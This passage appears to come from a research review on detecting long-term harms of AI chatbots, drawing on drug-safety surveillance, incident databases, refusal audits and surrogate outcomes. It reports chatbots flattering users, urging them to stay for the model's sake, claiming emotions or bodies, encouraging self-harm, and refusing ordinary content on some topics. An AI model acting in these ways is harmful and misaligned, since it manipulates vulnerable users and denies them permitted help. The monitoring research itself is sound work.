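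Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question, tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people increased their chatbot use, but greater use did not predict less connection. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

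Even if chatbot use comes before isolation, it may not have caused it. Slowly worsening depression could lead someone to use a chatbot in May and feel isolated in September without the chatbot contributing anything. The researchers recorded events such as breakups and relocations to reduce this problem, but a gradual change would be harder to record. Four months is also long enough for loneliness and chatbot use to each rise and fall several times.

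*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied users of Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters, simulated partners and other personas. The researchers surveyed 1,182 people, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used the chatbots intensively at first tended to keep doing so, and later used them more for companionship and shared more personal information. People who were more engaged at the second survey also spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being.

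The statistical links are small. Greater initial use predicted lower well-being only through continued use, and this indirect association was about −0.03 SD per 1 SD of initial use. The year between surveys only partly guards against reverse causation, because Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside the continued use and well-being it was supposed to connect. Their results are consistent with chatbots displacing friends and well-being then falling, but also with people who have fewer friends or lower well-being turning to chatbots.

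Dropout is a further problem. Of the original 1,182 participants, 63% did not return for the second survey. About 60% were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them, so the researchers could not contact them again. More than 90% of the roughly 480 people who could still be reached took part, so the losses came mostly from inactivity on Prolific rather than refusals. However, heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return.

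Dropout can make researchers underestimate or overestimate harm. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users come to serious harm, and that 37% of the unharmed users return for a second survey. If only 20% of the harmed users return, they make up about 6% of the second survey, and the researchers underestimate the harm. If 60% return, perhaps because they want to tell someone, they make up about 15%, and the researchers overestimate it. The researchers can't tell which has happened from the data of those who return.

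Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts the results for it. The method works best with a factor that affects whether people return but not the outcome. One candidate in this study was the number of tasks a person had already completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted returning. The correction reduces the bias from people dropping out but doesn't remove it, because it still relies on assumptions about those who left.

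Character.AI may also have changed the product during the surveys, which ran from September 2024 to May 2026. Zhang and colleagues had no access to the company's record of updates, so they can't separate the effects of an update from the effects of a year's use. A developer could separate them by recording which version each person used and when.

Kirk and colleagues ran their own copy of a model so that it would stay the same for the whole trial, but this meant studying a model much smaller than the leading ones of the time. A year-long trial with a fixed model would give a precise result, but many users would have replaced the product by the time the trial ended.

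### Where trials and observation agree and clash

The observational studies fairly consistently link greater use to worse outcomes, while most of the trials find little or no effect on health or loneliness. Part of this apparent conflict arises because the two kinds of study make different comparisons.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Time | Main social or health result |
|---|---|---|---|
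| Kirk and colleagues | Five degrees of warmth | 4 weeks | No effect of warmth on emotional or social health |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and types of topic | 4 weeks | No effect of assigned condition |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | 3 weeks | Lower social satisfaction with sycophancy |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 3 weeks | No significant overall effect |
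| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or one day without AI | 2 weeks, plus 2 of follow-up | Less loneliness without AI |
| Folk and Dunn | Changes in social use, not randomised | 12 months | Loneliness and use predict each other on one of two measures |
| Zhang and colleagues | More and less engaged users, not randomised | About 12 months | Lower well-being among more engaged users |

Most of the trials compare one chatbot with another. If every chatbot made people slightly lonelier by taking up their evenings, all the groups would become lonelier and the trial would find no difference between them. A null result for warmth or voice therefore doesn't rule out an effect of chatbot use itself. Zhao and colleagues' trial comes closest to testing that effect in existing users, and its results are consistent with observational evidence that AI can displace human company. It also found the effect among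 people who mostly wanted practical help, which suggests that the concern isn't limited to companion apps.

The trials and the surveys give conflicting results on the amount of use. Fang and colleagues found worse outcomes among people who spent more time with ChatGPT, and Zhang and colleagues found something similar on Character.AI. But in the deactivation trial, heavy daily users did not benefit more from stopping than light users did, although they should have if time with AI were the main cause of loneliness. Lonely people may choose to use chatbots more, which would create the correlation even if the extra time did no harm. It may also be that what people use AI for matters more than how long they use it.

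If the extra minutes caused the harm, a daily time limit set by the developer would help. If loneliness caused the extra minutes, the limit might only take away something lonely people found comforting, and the developer might do better to help them contact other people.

### From weeks to years

The decline in engagement that Kirk and colleagues measured shows how little a month of data can establish about a year. The trend probably levels off, but 20 sessions are too few to show where. If the gap between the warm and cold versions had kept closing by 0.36 points per session, people would have come to prefer the cold versions after about 32 sessions. After six months of weekday use, they would have rated the warm versions about 35 points lower than the cold ones, which hardly anyone would believe.

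If using a chatbot makes people slightly lonelier, the effect might fade as they adapt, stay constant, or grow as friends stop calling. Zhao and colleagues found that when people stopped using ChatGPT, loneliness fell more among long-time users than among newer ones, as we would expect if the effect builds up over years. But people chose when to open their accounts, and those who did so in 2023 may differ from those who did so in 2026 in how they work and socialise.

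Extending the trials would be difficult because participants drop out, products change, and it would be hard to keep a comparison group away from AI for years when schools and employers expect people to use it. Researchers could instead contact the participants of completed trials again after a year. Because the original assignment was random, a difference between the groups would be good evidence of a lasting effect, provided that enough people from each group replied. But this would measure the lasting effect of using a particular chatbot for one month, not the effect of using it for a year. To estimate the effect of a year's use, researchers would have to randomly assign the length of use (for example, one, three or twelve months) as well as the type of chatbot.

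## Incident reports and usage monitoring

Drug trials, like trials of chatbots, are often too small or too short to reveal every harm. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) notes that pre-approval drug studies generally include no more than 3,000 people and leave out many of the older, younger and sicker patients who will later take the drug. Regulators therefore keep looking for harms after approval, a practice called pharmacovigilance.

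### The arithmetic of detection

Statisticians use the rule of three to set an upper limit on a risk when no cases have been observed. If none of n people suffers a certain harm, the true risk is probably below 3/n. With a risk of p per person, the chance that none of the n people is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases therefore rules out a risk above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

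Such a trial would have an 86% chance of including no cases of a harm that affects 1 person in 20,000. Researchers would need 60,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A product with a million users is large enough for cases to occur, since 50 of those users will eventually be harmed. But the cases take time to appear, and somebody has to report them. Suppose that everyone starts on the same day, that the delay before harm is exponentially distributed with an average of 26 weeks, and that 5% of cases lead to a report. The share of cases that have appeared by week t is then 1 − e^(−t/26).

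| Week | Cases so far | Expected reports | Chance of at least one report | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 17% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 19.7 | 1.0 | 63% | 8% |
| 26 | 31.6 | 1.6 | 79% | 21% |
| 52 | 43.2 | 2.2 | 88% | 37% |
| No limit | 50 | 2.5 | 92% | 46% |

After two weeks, the developer will most likely have received no reports, although about four people will already have been harmed. Even after a year, it will probably have received fewer than three. Raising the reporting rate from 5% to 50% would help as much as having ten times as many users, without harming more people. If the harm appears only after months of use, the early rows of the table should all be close to zero.

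To judge risk from incident reports, a developer needs to compare the number of reports with a measure of use, such as the number of users or hours of use. Suppose a developer receives 30 reports in spring and 60 in autumn. If the number of users also doubled, the risk per user has not changed, and if it quadrupled, the risk per user has halved.

Detecting a delayed harm also requires a comparison group, because some of the same harm would happen anyway. Suppose 100 in a million people would be admitted to a psychiatric hospital within 26 weeks without using a chatbot, and using it causes 32 more admissions. Complete hospital records for a million users and a million similar non-users would show 132 admissions against 100, a gap about twice as large as chance typically produces. If only 5% of admissions in each group were detected, the comparison would be about 7 against 5, a difference chance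 could easily produce.

A record of which model version each person used, and when, can identify the cause. Suppose 12 of 15 reports come from users of one version and 3 from users of another that is equally popular. If both were equally harmful, the first would account for 12 or more of the 15 reports less than 2% of the time. The dates matter because the harm appears late. If the developer replaces a harmful model in week 13, about 20 of the 50 cases will have appeared. The other 30 people will fall ill while using the new version, if their earlier use was enough to cause the illness. Reports that list only the current version will then list the wrong model.

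### Spontaneous reports and disproportionality

In most countries, patients, doctors and manufacturers can report suspected drug reactions to a national database. These are called spontaneous reports because they aren't collected as part of a study. Regulators often don't know how many people took a drug or how many reactions went unreported, so they compare the reports with each other. Analysts use the term disproportionality when a reaction makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports.

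The same calculation would work for chatbots. Suppose a public database holds these complaints:

| | Worsened delusions | All other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chatbot | a = 12 | b = 388 | 400 |
| All other chatbots | c = 60 | d = 7,940 | 8,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = 3% ÷ 0.75% = 4

The usual conditions for flagging a result are a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*). The new chatbot meets all three, with a chi-square of about 20.

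The ratio can change even when the risk does not, because it is calculated from reports. Suppose the company then raises its prices and 1,200 users complain about their bills. The 12 reports of delusions are now 0.75% of the new chatbot's total, so the PRR drops to 1 and the signal disappears. A newspaper story about delusions could raise the ratio by prompting users of the new chatbot to report cases they would not otherwise have reported.

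For these reasons, Cutroneo and colleagues treat disproportionality as a first screen. Reviewers then check whether the suspected reaction is already known and read the individual reports to see whether the drug plausibly caused it. Many published studies stop at the ratio and present it as a risk, which some critics call "pharmacovigilance syndrome". The method works best for rare, serious events that drugs often cause. It suits loneliness poorly, because loneliness is common, has many causes, and few people would think to report it.

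### Testing the same data every week

Regulators want to detect problems early, so they test the data repeatedly. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If an analyst tested each week's new data separately at the 5% level, a harmless product would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing the running total each week instead lowers that chance, but it remains far above 5%.

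A sequential test corrects for this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes a widely used one, the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT). Before monitoring starts, analysts decide how often they will look and what overall chance of a false alarm they will accept, and from these they calculate a critical value. At each look they calculate how much better the data fit an increased risk than no increase. For simple counts, with n cases observed and μ expected, the score is

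n ln(n/μ) − (n − μ)

when n is larger than μ, and zero otherwise. Suppose the critical value is 3.5 and analysts expect 5 cases by now. An analyst who planned to look only once could raise the alarm at 10 cases, but 10 cases score just 1.9 on the sequential test. It takes 12 to pass the critical value. The extra two cases are the price of being allowed to look every week.

*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential methods generally assume that the data in earlier tests will not change, and the guarantee does not hold if they do. An AI developer can easily break this assumption, for example by regrading old conversations with a new classifier, much as OpenAI rescored earlier versions of GPT-5.

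A sequential test also doesn't protect against biased data. The team that built weekly testing into the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network of health records, first tried it on vaccines with known risks. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. The rate of recorded seizures had been rising, most likely because data collection had improved, and this made the newer vaccine look worse. A chatbot update could look dangerous for the same reason if it were released just as doctors started asking patients about chatbots.

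### Monitoring records instead of waiting for reports

The Vaccine Safety Datalink is an example of active surveillance, in which researchers search the records of a whole population. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set it up with several health insurers in 1990, and *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reports that the Datalink added rapid, repeated analysis in 2005. The records show who was vaccinated, when, and what happened next, so researchers have the total number of people vaccinated and the timing, which spontaneous reports lack.

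*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial of MaxSPRT on six years of records from about eight million insured people. MaxSPRT detected the known risks of four out of five drugs. It raised no alarm for two allergy medicines included as negative controls, meaning drugs that should not cause the harm in question.

Researchers can also compare a population with its own past. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* first estimated how often each illness normally occurs, then tested every month whether it was more common in the period after vaccination. To do the same for a chatbot, researchers would need to know who used it and when. Clinics record vaccinations but don't routinely record which chatbot a patient talks to.

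Danish researchers searched psychiatric records for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT", according to PsyPost. They found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that 38 patients had experienced potentially harmful consequences, most often worsened delusions (11 patients).

The true number is probably higher, because the search could find a case only if the patient mentioned a chatbot and someone wrote it down. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that notes mentioning chatbots became more common over time, though part of the increase may reflect greater awareness among staff. The search covered only those notes, so it can't show whether patients who used chatbots did worse than similar patients who didn't.

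### Proposals for AI

Balendran and colleagues use "algorithmovigilance", a term Peter Embi coined in 2021, for the same kind of surveillance of healthcare algorithms. They want patients, clinicians, hospitals and developers to be able to report a suspected AI reaction. Each report would describe the harm, the events leading up to it, other software involved and the version of the AI system. They also propose shared vocabularies, so that two hospitals with the same problem don't file it under different names.

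Dechallenge and rechallenge may be the most useful methods to borrow from drug safety monitoring. A doctor who suspects a drug is causing a reaction stops it to see whether the reaction goes away (dechallenge), and sometimes restarts it to see whether the reaction returns (rechallenge). Similarly, engineers can reproduce an AI system's error and then remove or change one component at a time. This should work well for a wrong dosage recommendation, since they can run the same input through the old and new versions within minutes. It works less well for a person's distress. Someone who stops using a chatbot and recovers might have recovered anyway, and having them resume using it to find out could be unethical.

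Other researchers have proposed a reporting system for AI in general. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that governments could build one gradually, without a large new agency. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) make a fuller case in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They reviewed 21 studies of existing reporting systems and compared the design of 11 systems in fields including drug safety, aviation and cybersecurity. They recommend requiring developers to report a narrow set of severe events and letting everyone else report the rest voluntarily.

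They want the compulsory part to be narrow because too many minor reports could hide the serious ones. As a way to encourage honesty, they point to protections like those in the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which shields people who report their own mistakes from some penalties. They warn that under-reporting is still a problem in voluntary systems with such protections.

Defining reportable incidents narrowly, as severe events, suits a case like a chatbot recommending a lethal dose, but it works poorly for slow harms. If a user gradually stops calling his sister, there is no severe event to report. His case would have to be reported voluntarily, and he may not know that anything is wrong.

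Whoever collects the reports also has to analyse them together. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) notes that many reporting systems handle each complaint separately and never look for patterns. It gives the example of reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, in the US vaccine reporting system. Splitting those reports by demographic group could have confirmed sooner who was affected.

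Suppose analysts expect 20 reports of some harm and receive 26, which happens by chance about 11% of the time. If all six extra reports come from young men, who normally account for 2 of the 20, that group has 8 reports instead of 2, which would happen by chance about once in 900 times. But an analyst who checks dozens of groups, or checks every week, will get some false alarms. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) therefore applies sequential tests to individual reports to find groups that a deployed system is harming.

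### Incident databases

Most public evidence about AI incidents comes from news stories. The AI Incident Database is a volunteer collection of more than 1,600 reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to extract incidents from international news and has more than 17,000 of them.

The monitor filed the Danish research as a single incident, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), so anyone counting entries would count 38 patients as one. The explanation given for the label is that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions". This is more than a search of clinical notes can establish, but someone reading the entry would think the causal question was settled.

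Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, checked the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Matching OECD entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general articles, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2 to at least 10,000, mainly because of two broad entries. One covered an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other covered an assessment of harmful chatbot personas on several platforms.

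They then estimated the totals another way. They took OpenAI's published figure for the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning, multiplied it by the number of US chatbot users, and then multiplied the result by the share of test answers that OpenAI had judged undesirable.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesirable answer | 2.4 million | 4 million |
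| Share with an undesirable answer | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, total harm grew while the average conversation became safer, a pattern Mengesha and colleagues call "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty, they give a 59% probability to this pattern, 10% to conversations having become more dangerous, and 32% to no clear answer.

Separating harm from exposure is valuable, but the finding that conversations became safer comes entirely from OpenAI's own tests. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by OpenAI's failure rate, so dividing harm by exposure just returns the failure rate. Those tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The calculation also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT.

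News-based databases also miss whatever journalists don't report and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children and found news-based collection biased towards sudden, alarming events with a legal trail. Dependency and slow persuasion rarely produce a single event that a journalist could report. Every account in that study also came through an adult, such as a reporter or a lawyer, so the data contain no child's own description of the harm.

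Publicity affects the number of incidents reported over time as well as the mix. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. It suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger. If so, reports could fall even as incidents become more common.

Mengesha and colleagues reply that a constant bias cancels out when analysts compare one year with the next. If databases record 1% of cases in both years, a doubling of entries means that cases doubled too. But media coverage of chatbots and suicide was not constant between 2024 and 2025, when lawsuits made the subject a major story. Negative controls could help, as they do in drug safety. Analysts could track complaints about problems that a model update could not have caused. If these rise as fast as complaints about delusions, publicity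 is the likelier explanation for both increases.

### Outside audits repeated over time

An outsider can detect some changes to a model without waiting for anyone to be harmed, by asking it the same questions every few weeks. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system they built to do this for refusals. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics and fixed the version of each page so that later edits could not affect the results. About every two weeks, the system asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat each page, and recorded which pages they refused to repeat.

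Overall refusal rates in September 2025 ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. Refusal rates on some topics changed without any announcement. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In the first week of September, GPT-5 went from refusing no pages on abortion to refusing 20% of them.

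The regular audit has only about ten pages on some topics, so two extra refusals can look like a policy change. To check the abortion result, Dai and colleagues ran several pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model explicitly refused the main page on abortion 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12. It never refused the control, a page on skilled workers. It refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although the regular audit had recorded that page as accepted.

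If the model refuses a page three quarters of the time, two successive audits will give different results for that page 37.5% of the time, even if the model has not changed. Repeating each request 20 times would make real changes much easier to recognise, but would cost 20 times as much.

An audit can date a change precisely without the developer's cooperation, but explaining the change is harder. Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion pills that same week, but Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they can only speculate about a connection. The audit asked models to recite Wikipedia pages, which few users do, and almost 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the page. The audit also measures only what the model does, so it can't show whether anyone went without information they needed.

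### Harms described on social media

People often describe a bad experience online long before a journalist or regulator hears about it. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (October 2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues analysed 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts that described harms or serious worries about AI, summarise each one and sort them into 12 categories and 47 narrower types.

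General frustration was the largest category, with 45% of the posts. Psychological distress accounted for 14%. About 8,500 posts described grief over the loss of an AI companion, a harm missing from the expert lists the researchers reviewed. These posts surged in August 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and the surges were visible within days.

Rowe and colleagues checked 100 of the filter's decisions by hand. They found that 35 of the 50 selected posts were about harm from AI, a precision of 70%, as was one of the 50 rejected posts. They therefore report that the filter found 97% of relevant posts (35 of 36). But the filter rejected roughly nine times as many posts as it selected, so each mistake among the rejected posts should count for much more. If 2% of the roughly 5.1 million rejected posts were relevant, the filter missed around 100,000 relevant posts and found about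 400,000, or 80%. This estimate rests on one error in a sample of 50, so the true figure could be well above or below 80%.

The posts can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to measure, but they are a poor guide to how common those harms are. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The number of posts also grows with the number of people using AI, and a large volume of ordinary complaints, like those about billing in the earlier example, could hide reports of serious harm.

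Monitoring posts detects problems fastest when many people notice the same event at once, as they did when GPT-4o disappeared. A harm that took 26 weeks on average to appear would produce scattered posts with no surge. Some people affected would never connect their trouble with the chatbot, and those who had withdrawn from other people might not post at all.

### Detecting risky replies

A developer can see conversations that never reach the news or Reddit. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (November 2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft proposed using these conversations to monitor risk without trying to diagnose users. They chose eight model behaviours that could plausibly contribute to psychological harm. Four are claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human past. The others are asking users to stay for the model's sake, presenting itself as better than human company,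 promising to agree whatever happens, and helping to invade someone else's privacy.

They generated 47,062 replies from several models and had another model label each one for all eight behaviours. They used these labelled replies to train a classifier that takes little compute to run. The classifier picks out suspicious replies, and a language model then judges them. On replies that a person had labelled, about 86% of this two-stage system's flags were correct, and it found 76% of the real cases. It performed worst on claims of emotion.

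The system flagged 14.9% of 6,237 replies from people whose conversations showed signs of delusion, and 1.5% of replies in WildChat, a general collection of chatbot conversations. The WildChat figure is doubtful because the paper reports that the language model flagged only 0.4% when used alone to judge every WildChat reply. The two-stage system is supposed to flag a reply only if that same model agrees, so it should not flag more replies than the model does alone.

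The flagged behaviours also came in clusters. After a reply that asked the user to stay for the model's sake, the next reply was about seven times as likely as average to do the same. Differences between conversations could explain this more simply than escalation within them. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 20% of the replies in one conversation out of ten, and never in the others. The average rate is 2%, but after one flagged reply the chance of another is 20%, ten times the average. To detect escalation, researchers would have to check whether the rate rises over the course of a conversation.

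Other errors depend on context. In conversations with the companion app Replika, the language model flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a physical body. Many of these were stage directions in role-play, such as a character giving a hug. A user who chose to role-play may understand that the chatbot has no body.

### From risky behaviour to harm

Akpinar and colleagues stress that a detection is not evidence that anyone has been harmed. In the earlier example, 50 of a product's million users come to harm. Suppose 20,000 users have repeated flags in their conversations, including 40 of those 50. Repeated flags would then be an excellent warning sign, since flagged users would be harmed almost 200 times as often as the rest. But 499 of every 500 flagged users would not come to harm. The pattern would justify investigating why the model behaves this way, but it would be weak grounds for treating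 any particular user as ill.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes clinicians' concern about compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, even when a chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. A user who talks to a polite, honest chatbot until four every morning would trigger none of the eight detectors. Recording the time and length of sessions might reveal the problem, although night-shift workers would produce the same pattern.

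To find out which patterns predict harm, researchers would have to link them to later measurements of users' health. Acting on flagged patterns makes this harder. *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) analyses the problem for a hypothetical algorithm that predicts nausea after surgery. Doctors give anti-nausea drugs to patients the algorithm rates as high risk, so fewer of those patients become sick, and researchers can no longer tell from the outcomes how good the predictions were.

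Similarly, if a developer switches every flagged user to a more cautious model and this protects them, the flags will seem not to predict harm. Feng and colleagues suggest that hospitals might assign anti-nausea treatment at random, since nausea isn't life-threatening. A developer could hardly withhold help at random from people who seem suicidal, but it could randomly vary milder responses, such as when to suggest a break.

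### Privacy

In this kind of monitoring, software examines very personal conversations. Akpinar and colleagues propose to score only the model's replies and to test detectors on artificial or donated conversations so that staff don't have to read live ones. They would also encrypt the results, restrict access to them, delete them when no longer needed and forbid their use to judge individuals.

These measures reduce the intrusion but don't remove it. A reply such as "I'm sorry your husband hit you again" reveals the user's secret even without the user's own words. A developer that tests only on old or artificial conversations also can't be sure how the detector performs on current ones, so the role-play errors could go unnoticed.

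Drug regulators face a similar conflict. Cutroneo and colleagues explain that reviewers often need a report's written narrative to judge whether a drug was responsible, but public databases omit it to protect patients' privacy. Researchers may have to request it from the regulator. Balendran and colleagues suggest limiting sensitive reports to designated analysts, or using differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is included. Noise of a few cases hardly matters in a total of 5,000, but it would obscure a rare harm that might produce only two reports in a year.

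Delayed harms make the conflict sharper, because someone has to connect what a person experienced in March with what happened to them in September. Deleting everything after 30 days would make that impossible. A developer could instead delete the text and keep only the model version and a weekly count of flagged replies for each account. With users' consent, researchers could later compare those counts with a health survey. If they found a link, however, they could no longer see what the model had written.

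## Predicting long-term effects from short tests

A developer that updates its model every six weeks will release eight more versions before a one-year study of the current one ends. The study might explain a harm, but its results would come too late to help the developer decide whether to release that version.

Online platforms have faced this problem longer than AI companies. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a day-long workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platform experiments typically last three days to three months, but the companies care most about results over a quarter or a year. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, too many to continue each one until its long-term result is known.

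Developers rely on surrogate outcomes, which are quickly measured results used to predict slower ones that matter more. Cancer researchers, for example, measure whether a tumour shrinks because they would have to wait years to learn whether patients live longer. A chatbot developer might use users' satisfaction after two weeks to predict their well-being after a year.

### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025; first circulated as a working paper in 2019) combines several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. The method needs historical data on people's short-term measures and long-term outcomes. It also needs data from a new experiment, showing which version each person got and their short-term measures, but not yet their long-term outcomes.

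Researchers use the historical data to fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the short-term measures. They then apply the formula to everyone in the experiment. The difference between the average predictions for the two groups is the estimated long-term effect. If the formula is linear, this comes to:

estimated long-term effect = b₁ × (effect on measure 1) + b₂ × (effect on measure 2) + …

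where each b is the weight that the historical data give to a measure.

The method relies on two assumptions besides random assignment or a good substitute for it. Surrogacy means that once researchers know a person's short-term measures and background, knowing which version that person used would not improve their prediction of the outcome. Comparability means that people with the same measures and background have the same pattern of outcomes in the historical data as in the experiment. Researchers can't test either assumption with these two datasets alone, because neither dataset contains the version, the measures and the outcome together.

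Suppose a developer finds in its records that well-being after a year, on a 100-point scale, is 0.3 points higher for each extra point of satisfaction at two weeks. A new update raises satisfaction by 5 points, so the index predicts a gain of 1.5 points in well-being. But the new version is so agreeable that people gradually stop confiding in their friends, which lowers their well-being by 4 points by the end of the year. The true effect is 1.5 − 4, a loss of 2.5 points.

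The developer could add a second measure, such as hours spent with friends. Suppose that each weekly hour adds 2 points of well-being, and that the update eventually reduces this time by two hours a week, but by only a quarter of an hour a week during the first two weeks. The index would still predict a gain of 1 point (1.5 − 0.5), because the developer measured time with friends before most of the decline had happened.

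Comparability can also fail. The 0.3 might come from earlier versions that pleased people by being useful, and it might not hold for one that pleases them by flattery. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who learns from informative advertisements that clicks predict purchases, then applies the rule to clickbait. Also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error. OpenAI's A/B test of its sycophantic GPT-4o update misled the company in a similar way, because users' approval no longer indicated what the company thought it did.

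The method can work well. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in California that had run as an experiment at several sites. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three others. Using six quarters of data, they came close to the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the long-term data. The surrogate was an early measurement of the outcome itself, since employment in the first 18 months is part of employment over nine years. Satisfaction and well-being are much less closely related than early and later employment.

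### A surrogate that improved while deaths rose

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a classic warning from medicine. Some people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and researchers expected drugs that suppress these beats to prevent sudden deaths. According to the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*, the investigators enrolled only patients in whom one of the drugs could suppress the extra beats, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. The drugs had therefore already passed the surrogate test, suppressing the extra beats, in every participant.

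NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Disturbances of heart rhythm caused two thirds of the deaths, so the drugs suppressed the minor irregularities but did not prevent the fatal ones and evidently caused some of them.

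The investigators stopped testing those two drugs in April 1989 and continued with a third, moricizine. According to Veeva's clinical trial listing, they stopped that part early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should no longer give such patients treatments designed solely to suppress these extra beats.

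If the investigators had measured only heartbeats, they would have declared this a success. They discovered the harm because they also counted deaths and compared them with deaths in a placebo group.

### Holdouts and what users learn

The most direct way to check a surrogate is to keep a random group of users, called a holdout, on the old version. A developer can do this after a staged rollout. If the short test was wrong, the developer finds out late but can correct the surrogate before relying on it again.

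Experts at the workshop thought that long-term effects rarely go in the opposite direction from short-term ones. At Netflix, for example, a two-week test would have led to the same decision as a two-month test in 95% of 200 experiments. The size of an effect is less stable than its direction. A badge feature at Pinterest first raised daily use by 7%, but the increase later fell to 2.5%. On the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could more than double between two months and a year.

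The exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues collected often involve the quality of what people see:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | People spent less time on Facebook | After a year, they spent more than the comparison group |
| Facebook removed some quality rules from a random group's feed | Activity was higher by most measures after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
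| YouTube gave "trashy" videos a lower ranking | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | It had recovered and passed the holdout group's after three months |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | People put more effort into refining searches | They gradually came back less often |

The workshop participants suspected that reversals are overrepresented in published work because they make better stories. But making a chatbot more flattering and less accurate also changes its quality, so AI developers should find little reassurance in the average across all experiments. The Netflix comparison also covered no more than two months.

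Effects can change because users learn. In work published in 2015, Google studied "ad blindness", in which people who see poor ads learn to ignore ads in general. If a test compares clicks while one group sees more ads, it mixes two effects. That group has more ads to click on but may also be learning not to click.

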